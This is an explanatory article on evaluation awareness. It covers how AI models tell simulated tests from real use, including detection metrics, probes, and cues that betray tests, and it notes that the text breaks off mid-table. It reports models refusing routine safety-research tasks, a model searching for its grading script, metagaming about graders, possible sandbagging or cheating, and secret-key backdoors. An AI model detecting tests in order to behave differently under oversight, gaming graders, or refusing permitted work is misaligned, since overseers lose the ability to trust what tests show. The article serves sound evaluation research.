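# Why simulated test inputs for AI models are hard to make indistinguishable from real use

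## What would make a test input indistinguishable from a real one?

Simulated test inputs are invented requests, conversations and working environments that AI developers give a model to learn how it will behave with real users. Such a test is called an evaluation, and real use of the model, by outside customers or inside the company that built it, is called deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence behind the industry's safety cases, the arguments companies use to justify releasing a model. But current models can often recognize that an input is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. One response is to build test inputs that a model cannot tell from real ones, which requires defining "cannot tell".

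Suppose a woman runs a small online shop, and the script that imports her orders keeps giving late-evening orders the next day's date. She opens a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, change them and run commands on her computer, and types "dates wrong again on the late orders, can you look". The software around the model, called the harness, puts her message at the end of a much longer input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this input for OpenAI's Codex agent. It starts with a system message, followed by definitions of the tools the model may use, general instructions, a note on which folders the model may write to and when it needs permission, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the current folder and type of command line. When the model issues a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the input and sends everything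 back to the model for the next step, sometimes hundreds of times before the model replies to the user.

In the simulated version, a tester writes a seed instruction, which is a short brief for the situation. A user wants a date fault fixed in an order-import script, and the tester wants to see whether the target model, the one under test, repairs the script or quietly edits the check that the script fails. A second model, the simulator, builds everything else. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Petri, an open-source testing tool. The simulator, which Petri calls the auditor, sets the system prompt, can define the tools, sends the user's messages and writes the response to every tool call. If the target model asks to open a file, the simulator makes up the file's contents.

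| What the target model sees | Real session | Invented session |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tools | The harness's own text and tools, plus any the user has connected | Text and tools that the simulator writes or the tester copies from a real harness |
| Messages | A person with a real fault types them | The simulator writes them from the seed instruction |
| Files | They existed before the session, along with everything else on the disk | They come into being when the target model opens them |
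| Tool responses | Output of programs that actually ran | Text composed to look like such output |

Some tests run real programs in a sealed-off copy of a project, so the differences in the last two rows are smaller for those tests. The full record of either session is called a transcript, and the two transcripts may contain the same request.

Developers have good reasons to use the invented sessions in the right-hand column. Before release, they have no real users to observe. Some of the behaviour that worries them most would arise only in settings where nobody yet uses the model, and a failure there would do real damage. An invented session also lets the tester change one detail and keep the rest the same. Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and built each scenario from four such details, including whether the research threatened to replace the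 target model and whether a user was present.

Testing a model on invented sessions shows only how it behaves in those sessions. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a clean benchmark result can't support conclusions about deployment "without a linking assumption", namely that the model would behave the same way in the real situation. The paper also compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real chat traffic and found measurable differences. This is weaker evidence of unrealistic test inputs than it seems, because the collections imitate attackers and might still closely resemble real attacks.

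A tester also cannot assume that the result errs in only one direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises that nothing in a simulation has consequences. It may also underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### The distinguishing game

The standard way to make "cannot tell" exact is a game. Let E be the distribution of test inputs and D the distribution of deployment inputs, where an input is everything the model sees. A referee tosses a fair coin, draws one input from E or from D accordingly, and shows it to a discriminator, which may be any judge, model or human. The discriminator guesses where the input came from. Pure guessing is right half the time, and the best possible discriminator reaches

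best accuracy = 1/2 + TV(E, D)/2

TV is the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that E and D give to any one set of inputs. For a finite list of possible inputs, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each input. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the formula. The best discriminator guesses whichever distribution gives the input more probability, so it errs only where the two overlap. The overlap has total size 1 − TV, and the coin toss gives each distribution a probability of 1/2, so the error rate is half the overlap, or 1/2 − TV/2.

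As an example with made-up numbers, suppose only the state of the project folder varies. In deployment, 60% of folders are cluttered, 30% are tidy and 10% are bare, containing only what the task needs. In testing, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The differences are 40, 0 and 40 points, so TV is 0.4 and the best accuracy is 70%. The best rule is to guess "real" for cluttered folders, "test" for bare ones and either for tidy ones.

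Most detection studies report AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a discriminator rates a randomly drawn test input more test-like than a randomly drawn real one, with ties counting half. AUC is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.76 for the folders above. It does not depend on a cut-off score or on the proportion of test inputs to real ones.

The game's limit on guessing also applies to behaviour, because a model can treat tests and deployment differently only through differences in what it observes. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this with the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The paper's upper bound on the total variation distance between a model's behaviour in testing and in deployment is √(2I), where I is the information that the model's observations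 carry about which setting it is in. By the same reasoning, the rate of any behaviour can differ between testing and deployment by at most TV(E, D). If TV(E, D) is 0, test results carry over fully to deployment, whatever the model's motives.

A model can reach this bound in the folder example. If it edits the check instead of the script whenever the folder is cluttered, it edits the check in 20% of tests and 60% of real sessions, a gap of exactly 0.4.

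The bound also shows that accuracy close to chance is only weak reassurance. If the TV is 0.02, the best possible discriminator is right 51% of the time, and a study would need about 10,000 trials for that figure to be two standard errors above chance. Yet the same TV allows a behaviour that never occurs in testing to occur in one real session in fifty. The bound doesn't imply that a model will behave this way, but one in fifty would be a high rate for a rare and serious failure.

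### Indistinguishable to whom?

The formula describes the best possible observer, one that knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited time. When TV is 0, even this observer cannot tell test inputs from real ones.

A weaker standard requires only that no observer with limited computation can tell test inputs from real ones. The gap between the two standards can be enormous, and cryptography relies on it. A pseudorandom generator might stretch 128 random bits into 256. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so its output is at a TV of almost 1 from true randomness, and an observer with unlimited time could detect it by listing every string the generator can make. But for a good generator, nobody knows an efficient method that does noticeably better than guessing. Srivastava shows that the same gap can work against testers. On standard cryptographic assumptions,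 there can be models that misbehave only on inputs prepared with a secret key, and no tester who lacks the key and works in realistic time can tell such a model from a safe one.

Indistinguishability to one particular model is a still weaker standard. Souly and colleagues claim that their own simulator meets it on ordinary coding tasks. This is enough for testing that one model, since its behaviour cannot depend on differences it cannot detect. But it is hard to establish, because a discriminator's score shows only how well it did under one way of asking. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's AUC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability to tell simulated inputs from real ones. It also doesn't show that the next model will miss the same differences.

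Simulated inputs can also become easier to detect as the observer sees more of them. Suppose TV is 0.05 for a single input, so that the best accuracy is 52.5%. For 20 independent inputs from the same source, a lemma of Srivastava's gives an upper bound of 0.64 on TV, and so 82% on the best accuracy. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the extreme case of an image generator that always produces the same convincing picture. The picture passes as real on its own, but anyone who sees a stream of the generator's output can immediately tell that it is fake. A simulator has the same fault if every user it invents is the same believable shopkeeper. A target model usually sees one session at a time, which helps the tester, though a model whose training data included earlier tests would have seen something more like the stream.

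### Why "realistic" is the wrong instinct

Theis's paper is about images, but its argument applies to any kind of data. He calls something realistic if it is a plausible sample from a given distribution, so realism is always relative to that distribution. A scan of a handwritten digit is a poor example of a photograph but a good example of a scanned digit. Similarly, a request that would fit in a programming textbook may be out of place among the requests shopkeepers type.

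A highly probable input is not necessarily a realistic one. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. A simulator that chooses the most common option at every point (the most popular language, the most frequent fault, a complete and polite request) has the same problem, because each choice is common but the combination may almost never occur. Statisticians usually fix this by requiring a sample to have *typical* probability, neither too high nor too low, but Theis shows that this also fails. With a fair coin, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so every sequence counts as typical, including 100 heads.

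Both measures assess how probable a sample is if it came from the distribution. To judge whether it did come from there, an observer has to weigh the distribution against other explanations. Theis's proposed score for unrealism is −log P(x) − K(x), where P(x) is the probability of the sample x and K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For 100 fair coin tosses, the first term is always 100 bits. A jumbled sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its score is near zero. A sequence of 100 heads has a very short description ("print 1 a hundred times"), so its score is high. No program can compute K exactly, so the score can only be approximated in practice.

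The other shortcut is to ask a person whether a sample looks right. Theis defines realism by the verdict of an ideal observer, who catches flaws that people would miss, and treats human judgement as an imperfect approximation of that verdict. A tester who finds an invented transcript convincing has run the distinguishing game once, with one discriminator of unknown skill, and the target model may be better at telling the transcript from a real one.

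### Being able to tell, noticing, and acting

Writers often use "evaluation awareness" for three different things, and evidence about one of them easily passes for evidence about another.

Souly and colleagues measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked. They either show the model two transcripts and ask which is more likely to be a test, or load one transcript as if the model had just taken part in it and ask whether it was a test or real use.

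A model's tendency to notice tests without being asked is harder to measure. The usual method is to search its written reasoning and replies for mentions of testing, which are called verbalised evaluation awareness. This gives only a lower bound, because a model may register the difference without writing it down. Souly and colleagues found no such mentions from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six open-weight models it studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using only the models' internal activations, though this does not show that the models use the difference.

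The linking assumption depends directly on whether the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test. To find out, researchers can hold the task fixed, vary how test-like it looks, and compare what the model does. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, using 2,587 matched pairs of prompts on one small open model. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the prompt described the situation as hypothetical instead of real. Compliance barely changed, and most of the difference was a rise in ambiguous answers.

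None of the three determines the others. Souly and colleagues often saw a model raise the possibility of a test, do the task anyway and later reason as if the situation were real. Behaviour can also shift without any clear belief behind it. Nayan and colleagues tried different framings of harmful requests on 35 open models. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered it by 4.8. If those shifts came from the models' beliefs about whether they were being tested, the two framings should have had opposite effects.

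Across the whole set of experiments, only one of 15 correlations between measures of detection, internal representation and behaviour was statistically significant. It was between detection and resistance to framing (−0.79), meaning that models better at spotting tests tended to change their safety behaviour more with the framing. These were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for the largest commercial ones. The results are still a good reason not to treat a detection score as a measure of how wrong a test result is.

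## How well can current models tell test inputs from real ones?

When asked directly, current models do far better than chance at spotting tests, but they still make many mistakes. The first large measurement came from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, May 2025). As Li and colleagues describe it, nine leading models had to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into evaluations and real use. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, where a model uses tools to carry out a task. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human baseline as about 0.92, so people still did better overall than the best model.

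### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues showed a model a transcript and asked whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues' benchmark, EvalDetectBench, uses the same method with newer transcripts and a different way of choosing the questions. It contains 746 transcripts, of which 413 are from tests (315 chats and 98 agentic) and 333 are from real use (188 chats and 145 agentic). The tests come from 29 benchmarks, including several that developers use in their safety reports. Most of the real transcripts are coding sessions that developers have published or chats that users have shared online.

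Li and colleagues reran the agentic tests with each model they studied, so each model judged its own sessions. If they had used a fixed set of old transcripts, a model might have reacted to another model's habits instead of to the test.

Li and colleagues also chose the questions separately for each model. Needham and colleagues had picked five that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues tried every combination of up to five questions from a pool of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts, and kept the combination with the highest AUC. A transcript's score is the share of those questions to which the model answers "test". The best questions varied a lot between models. One question was selected for five of the six leading commercial models but did no better than chance for the sixth, GPT-5.4.

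| Developer | Models, oldest first | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four developers of open models | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model in each commercial family scores highest, though the difference between Anthropic's models may partly reflect size, since Haiku is its small model. None of these models is newer than March 2026, and later ones may well do better. It is harder to say how much models have improved since Needham's study, because it used a different collection of transcripts.

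Li and colleagues report AUC only for chat and agentic transcripts together, so their results neither confirm nor refute Needham's much higher agentic score. In one of their side experiments, six models judged real coding sessions and, averaged over two questions, answered "test" about half the time, which suggests that agentic transcripts aren't always easy to classify. This may exaggerate the difficulty, because the models saw the sessions without the original tool definitions, which could have made real work look staged.

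In the same experiment, the discriminators were partly judging the assistant instead of whether the session was real. All of them rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the assistant the most realistic. Which model was the assistant accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and it still mattered after the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages. Li and colleagues then cut each session down to the user's first message and compared two versions, one with the original assistant's reply and one with a reply by the judging model. The share of variation that depended on the original assistant was 63% lower with the judging model's reply. So these models are responding in good part to the style of the replies, which testers can't control by writing realistic inputs. Correcting the scores statistically for this effect raised AUC by a further 0.03 to 0.07 for the six leading models,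 so the figures in the table are probably a little low.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The transcripts labeled real include 20 from an Anthropic collection of conversations in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Calling one of these a test is defensible, but the scoring counts it as a mistake.

The most useful result on simulated inputs is for Petri, whose sessions had the lowest average score, by a small margin, of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared. Averaged over the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "test" 97% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 91% and GPT-5.4 62%.

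GPT-5.4's figure is lower partly because of the questions used. On a benchmark made from real software faults, it almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the request, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the request came from. Both answers are defensible, since somebody once needed the fault fixed and it was later reused in a benchmark.

An AUC from direct questions is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability. Li and colleagues also treat it as an upper bound on what the model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it on its own. One weakness of this upper bound is that the question itself may make the model more suspicious. AUC doesn't change if this raises the scores of tests and real sessions equally, but it may not. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, and Li and colleagues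 know of no study that has checked this.

### Reading what the model writes

Searching a model's reasoning and replies for mentions of testing avoids asking it a leading question, but this usually turns up very little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* collected 3,000 replies from each of six open models to prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and had GPT-5.4 grade them for signs of evaluation awareness. Rates ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B, and nearly all of the Olmo3-32B replies counted in that rate contained only weak or ambiguous hints. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that most open models almost never stated such awareness in scenarios that tempt an agent to act against its instructions. But Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet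 reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some runs.

These rates are lower bounds, because a model can leave its suspicion unstated and the search can miss some of what it does write. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it. They needed extensive manual reading to find these terms, which a keyword search would have missed.

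The method can also overcount test awareness. A reader of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) pointed out that its counts included remarks such as "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries". Real users also test a chatbot's boundaries, so a model that writes this may believe it is talking to a real user.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for a distinction between test and real inputs inside a model, without questioning it or waiting for it to write anything. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build the probe, they record the activations for pairs of prompts that differ in whether they suggest a test, then subtract the average for one side from the average for the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and they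 can score any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In their simplest set of pairs, both versions contain a question about whether the model is being evaluated and differ only in the answer, yes or no. They trained six kinds of probe at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best layer for each kind. On short texts labelled as testing or deployment, the six selected probes had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.83. The probe trained on the yes-or-no pairs scored 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a rule based only on prompt length and 0.52 for a random direction. The probes' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layers using the same texts.

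They then applied this probe to four collections of prompts and conversations for studying deception. It classed 37% of one collection as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the others. But it also reacted to ordinary users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, which suggests that it partly detects layout.

Devbunova tested that possibility on a smaller Llama model. She trained a probe in a common way, to separate benchmark questions from real chat requests. She then had another model rewrite real requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe misclassified 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test worded as casual conversation. When she retrained it on tests and real requests in both formats, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and caught all the conversational tests.

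All the conversational tests came from one dataset, and one model did all the rewriting, so the retrained probe could have learned to recognise those two sources. Devbunova's result still counts against studies that compare benchmarks with chat logs and treat a high probe score as proof that a model represents "being tested". The same objection may apply to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which used the Llama study's probe method on models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and, in Devbunova's summary, found that the probe signal grew with size. That growth might only mean that larger models represent format more clearly.

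Probe scores also do little to predict which prompts will make a model mention testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared the two prompt by prompt and found a correlation no higher than 0.19 in any layer of any model. For most of the models, a random direction did about as well. The probe's direction can still influence what a model writes, since pushing the activations towards the test-like side during writing made the model mention testing more often.

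### Comparing transcripts side by side

A discriminator can also look at a test transcript and a real one together. It then knows that exactly one of them is fake and has a genuine example for comparison, which a model in the middle of a session never has. The result ought to be closer to an upper bound on what the model could notice. Researchers who try to make simulators more realistic usually report it as a realism win rate, which they calculate as follows:

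1. They have a simulator produce a set of test transcripts and collect a set of real ones. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* (2026) used 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and 20 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.
2. They show a discriminator one transcript of each kind and ask it to rank them from least to most realistic. That study used the target model as the discriminator, since the target is the model the test has to convince.
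3. They repeat this for many pairs.
4. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the discriminator ranks the test transcript as the more realistic one.

A realism win rate of 50% means the discriminator can't tell simulated transcripts from real ones, and 0% means it is always right. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that using real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised Petri's average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in one family of tests. If the discriminator gave each transcript a fixed score and ranked each pair by those scores, the win rate would equal 1 − AUC. AUC would then have fallen from about 0.95 to 0.67, which would be a large improvement in realism.

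In experiments from March and April 2026, Menon found that discriminators don't behave this consistently. She had Petri generate ten coding sessions, five testing whether a model would resist shutdown and five testing whether it would tamper with monitoring. She paired each with ten WildChat conversations and showed every pair in both orders to two discriminators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

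Both models favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the test transcript from first to second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 points for Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but took it for genuine research work when it came second.

Menon then showed the same discriminators one transcript at a time and asked for a realism score from 0 to 10. No test transcript had a higher average score than any real one, so the scores implied a realism win rate of 0%. In the side-by-side comparisons, averaged over both orders, Sonnet 4.5 ranked the test transcript as more realistic in 28% to 45% of pairs, depending on the scenario, and Opus 4.5 did so in 4.4% to 7%. The side-by-side comparison should have been the easier task, but both models did worse at it than with single transcripts,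 so their side-by-side results were not an upper bound on how well they could tell test transcripts from real ones.

Showing each pair in both orders, which Menon recommends, only partly removes the effect of order. Suppose a discriminator picks the second transcript in 40% of pairs regardless of content and gets the rest right. It mistakes the test transcript for the real one 40% of the time when the test transcript comes second and never when it comes first, so the balanced rate is 20%, although none of the errors come from the transcripts' content. On this rough model, order alone would produce 15 to 22 points of Sonnet 4.5's rate and at least half of Opus 4.5's. A discriminator that always picked the second transcript would give a balanced rate of 50%, the score for perfect realism.

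Menon's experiment was small, and its 0% may overstate how easy the test transcripts were to spot. WildChat consists of chatbot conversations, while the invented sessions were agentic coding work, so a discriminator could have told them apart by type. The prediction also came from scores averaged over three trials, which removes random variation that the individual side-by-side verdicts still contain.

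Even so, published win rates are more reliable for comparing methods than as absolute measurements. If one method scores 5% and another 33% with the same discriminator, real transcripts and treatment of order, the second has probably made the transcripts more realistic to that discriminator. The 33% doesn't show that a target model would be fooled a third of the time, and it isn't comparable with a rate from a different discriminator. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* (2026), for instance, used Sonnet 4.5, the model with the larger order effect. When Menon tried Kissane and colleagues' method on her own scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 showed the same preference for the second transcript, but in a pilot of 50 comparisons Opus 4.5 never chose the test transcript, even when it came second.

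### How evaluation awareness grows during training

The best-documented rise in evaluation awareness comes from work that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025. They studied a stage of OpenAI's o3 training that used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This stage was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers also ran tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, and the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of those tests had been part of the training.

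OpenAI's post presents evidence that the model wasn't mentioning testing more often simply because it was writing more. In a scenario about falsifying logs, its reasoning stayed about the same length, while the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders or oversight rose steadily. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call such reasoning metagaming. It is broader than evaluation awareness, since a model can reason about what will earn a reward without deciding whether it is in a test.

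The researchers think that metagaming may grow because it helps the model get high scores. It rose on capability tests as well as alignment tests, although explicit talk of alignment testing stayed at zero on the capability tests. It also depended on incentives. In a question-and-answer test, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased over training when they told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, adds that a late version of the model regularly searched its working folder for the script that would grade it. These results fit the explanation but don't show which training tasks led to the metagaming.

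Training for good behaviour can have a similar effect. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, says that some of the alignment training in the joint study at least doubled evaluation awareness. Awareness rose even though the researchers had removed training examples that mentioned testing, so the model wasn't just copying them. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over training. Hobbhahn believes that most of this increase came from alignment training, and that the o3 increase came from capability training.

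Outsiders can check such claims on the Olmo models, because their developer releases copies from every stage of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence* tested these copies on 444 harmful or adversarial prompts. At the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text, about 1.2% of its readable chains of reasoning mentioned a test. The rate was much higher in the next stage, where the model learned to imitate example answers. It fell sharply after a stage that taught the model to prefer one of two answers, then rose by about half on average during reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade.

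The training data explain part of this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 had written the answers for the imitation stage, and 21% of its answers to a set of safety prompts mentioned testing, so the model was partly learning to copy DeepSeek-R1's tendency to mention testing. The drop in the preference stage is harder to explain, because 8% of the preferred answers mentioned testing, against 1.6% of the rejected ones. The post suggests that 8% was still low enough to bring the rate down. A commenter objected that this kind of training works on the difference between the two answers, and so should have raised the rate. There is no comparable analysis of the reinforcement learning stage, because the developer didn't release the answers the model produced during it.

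*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also followed the Olmo models through training, using the honesty prompts from MASK. Mentions of testing showed a similar increase after the imitation stage and another in the final reasoning stage, but the preference stage made almost no difference in the 32-billion-parameter model. The drop may therefore depend on the prompts or the grader. The study's probes could already separate tests from real prompts in the base model and improved with the imitation stage. After that, the internal direction they measured stayed nearly the same, even as the models' rate of mentioning testing changed.

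A falling rate of metagaming is hard to interpret. In the log-falsification scenario, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of runs at the end of o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or not to write down its reasoning about graders. They were still working on a way to tell which.

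## What gives a simulated input away, and does removing it change behaviour?

Souly and colleagues divide the signs of a test into two kinds. Task-driven cues come from the situation itself, such as an unusual chance to do harm, and a tester can't remove them without changing the test. Environment-driven cues come from how the situation is simulated, such as tool responses that contradict each other, and a better simulator could in principle avoid them. The table gives invented examples of both kinds for the shopkeeper with the date fault.

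| Cue | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-like format | The request lists numbered requirements and asks for one correct answer | Environment |
| Placeholder values | Every customer has the name John Doe and every order costs 100.00 | Environment |
| Implausible user | The shopkeeper names the faulty function and thanks the model after each step | Environment |
| Inconsistent tool responses | A file has 40 lines in the folder listing and 200 when the model opens it | Environment |
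| Convenient temptation | The check that the script fails is in the same folder, and a comment explains that nobody reviews changes to it | Mostly task |

The last example combines a feature the test needs with one it doesn't. The model must be able to edit the check, but the test would work without the comment. A tester might add the comment to make sure the model notices the opportunity, and the comment then looks more staged than the opportunity itself. Souly and colleagues saw similar problems in the standard version of Petri. Without detailed guidance, its simulator could invent suspiciously convenient tools, write obviously fake tool responses and play an unconvincing user.

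None of these cues proves that an input is a test. Real projects also contain names like John Doe, and some real users write numbered requirements. A cue is evidence of a test only to the extent that it is more common in tests than in real use.

Exam-like format is a strong cue for the smaller open models. Devbunova's first probe classed nearly all real requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format, but almost none when only their tone was changed, to formal and academic, so it was reacting to layout rather than style. Nayan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked open models directly whether a prompt was a test. Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.68 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.51 on Devbunova's mixed-format prompts, because it called nearly every exam-style prompt a test. The best of the 32 models reached only 0.62 on the mixed-format prompts.

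### Separating the task from the environment

Souly and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and their case study shows how to measure the two kinds of cue separately. They needed real sessions for comparison and used their own. AISI staff work with Claude Code, and the researchers rebuilt full transcripts from logs of the requests that it sent to Anthropic. A language model then summarised each session as a task, and the researchers gave these tasks to their simulator. They also ran the simulator on their scenarios about sabotaging safety research, which gave them three sets of sessions:

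| Sessions | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's own use of Claude Code | Real | Real |
| Ordinary tasks, rerun in simulation | Summarised from real sessions | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Invented | Simulated |

A model that can distinguish ordinary simulated sessions from real ones is detecting cues in the environment, while one that can identify only the sabotage scenarios is detecting cues in the task.

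The researchers had also rebuilt Petri's environment to resemble Claude Code. They intercepted the agent's requests and copied its tools, its request pattern and how it manages a long context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and wrote the tool responses.

| Target model | Accuracy on ordinary tasks, side by side | Sabotage-study runs that mention a possible test | Refusals of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
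| Claude Opus 4.1 | Below chance | Generally fewer than the other Claude models | Few |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below chance | 26.5%, or 36.3% with reasoning | Frequent |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 62% | 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning | Frequent |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | None, but its reasoning was hidden | Few |

So the simulated environment gave little away on ordinary tasks. When the researchers asked models about a single session afterwards, instead of showing them two side by side, the models also called ordinary simulated sessions tests about as often as real ones. But all three Claude models rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real sessions, and often gave the high stakes and sensitive subject as the reason. Rebuilding the environment still helped somewhat, since Sonnet 4.5 judged the rebuilt version's sabotage sessions less test-like than those from standard Petri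 in 74% of comparisons.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any model. The models' near-chance accuracy on ordinary tasks is not evidence that this result would hold in real use, because they could recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. There is anecdotal evidence that the refusals, at least, carry over to real use. When AISI staff used Sonnet 4.5 in their real work, it refused to format some descriptions of the test scenarios and, on another occasion, to edit transcripts so that models would mistake tests for deployment.

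The near-chance result has two weaknesses. A model that reliably picks the wrong session has noticed a difference and misread it, so accuracy below chance does not show that the model cannot tell the sessions apart. A later model might read the same difference correctly. The real sessions also came from an office whose staff build tests, so their work may look unusually test-like, which would make simulated sessions harder to distinguish from real ones. The result might have been different with sessions from users in other jobs, such as shopkeepers.

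*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that, in its scenarios for open models, evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. The awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed system-prompt instructions about the model's own thinking. This suggests that deleting a few lines of the prompt can remove some cues that seem to belong to the task.

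### Why flawless text is not enough

Suppose a simulator writes perfect text, so that nothing in the execution distinguishes a test from a real session. The situation can still give the test away by being rare. Say that 1% of a model's inputs are tests, that every test contains a certain high-stakes situation, and that one real session in 100,000 contains it too. Out of a million inputs, 10,000 are tests, and all of them contain the situation. Of the 990,000 real sessions, about ten do. The probability that an input with this situation is a test is therefore

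10,000 / (10,000 + 9.9) ≈ 99.9%

In the distinguishing game, this puts the total variation distance at 0.99999 or more, however good the writing is.

Testers can lower the probability that an input containing the situation is a test by making the situation as rare in tests as it is in real use. Such an input is then a test only 1% of the time, but the tester needs about 100,000 runs to see the situation once. Alternatively, testers can run fewer tests. With one test per million inputs, the probability falls to about 9%, and a developer whose model handles a billion sessions could still run a thousand tests. That doesn't help before release, when the model has no real users.

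Tests can still predict how a model will behave in real use even if it mistakes real sessions for tests. If the ten real sessions look exactly like the 10,000 tests, the model will behave the same way in both. But the real sessions may contain some detail that the tests lack, and a model could behave well by default and change only when it sees that detail. The situation being tested may also become more common in real use. If the developer starts using the model for this kind of work, and one real session in a hundred contains the situation, the probability that a session containing it is a test drops to about 50%. The model's behaviour when it was nearly certain it was being tested is then weak evidence of what it will do.

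A model can at best roughly estimate the rates in this calculation, from what it learned in training about what real users and testers ask for. But the Claude models that cited high stakes as a sign of testing made a crude version of the same inference.

### Rewriting test prompts to look real

If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, removing the cues should change the test's results. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* with 371 role-play prompts from a collection for studying deception. Each prompt gives the model a character and a situation, and comes with an honest and a deceptive sample answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote every prompt seven times in a shorter, more conversational style. The researchers scored the versions with the probe that Nguyen and colleagues had built from yes-or-no pairs, and kept the version of each prompt that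 scored as most like deployment. Six models answered the original and rewritten prompts, and other language models classified the answers.

| Model | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
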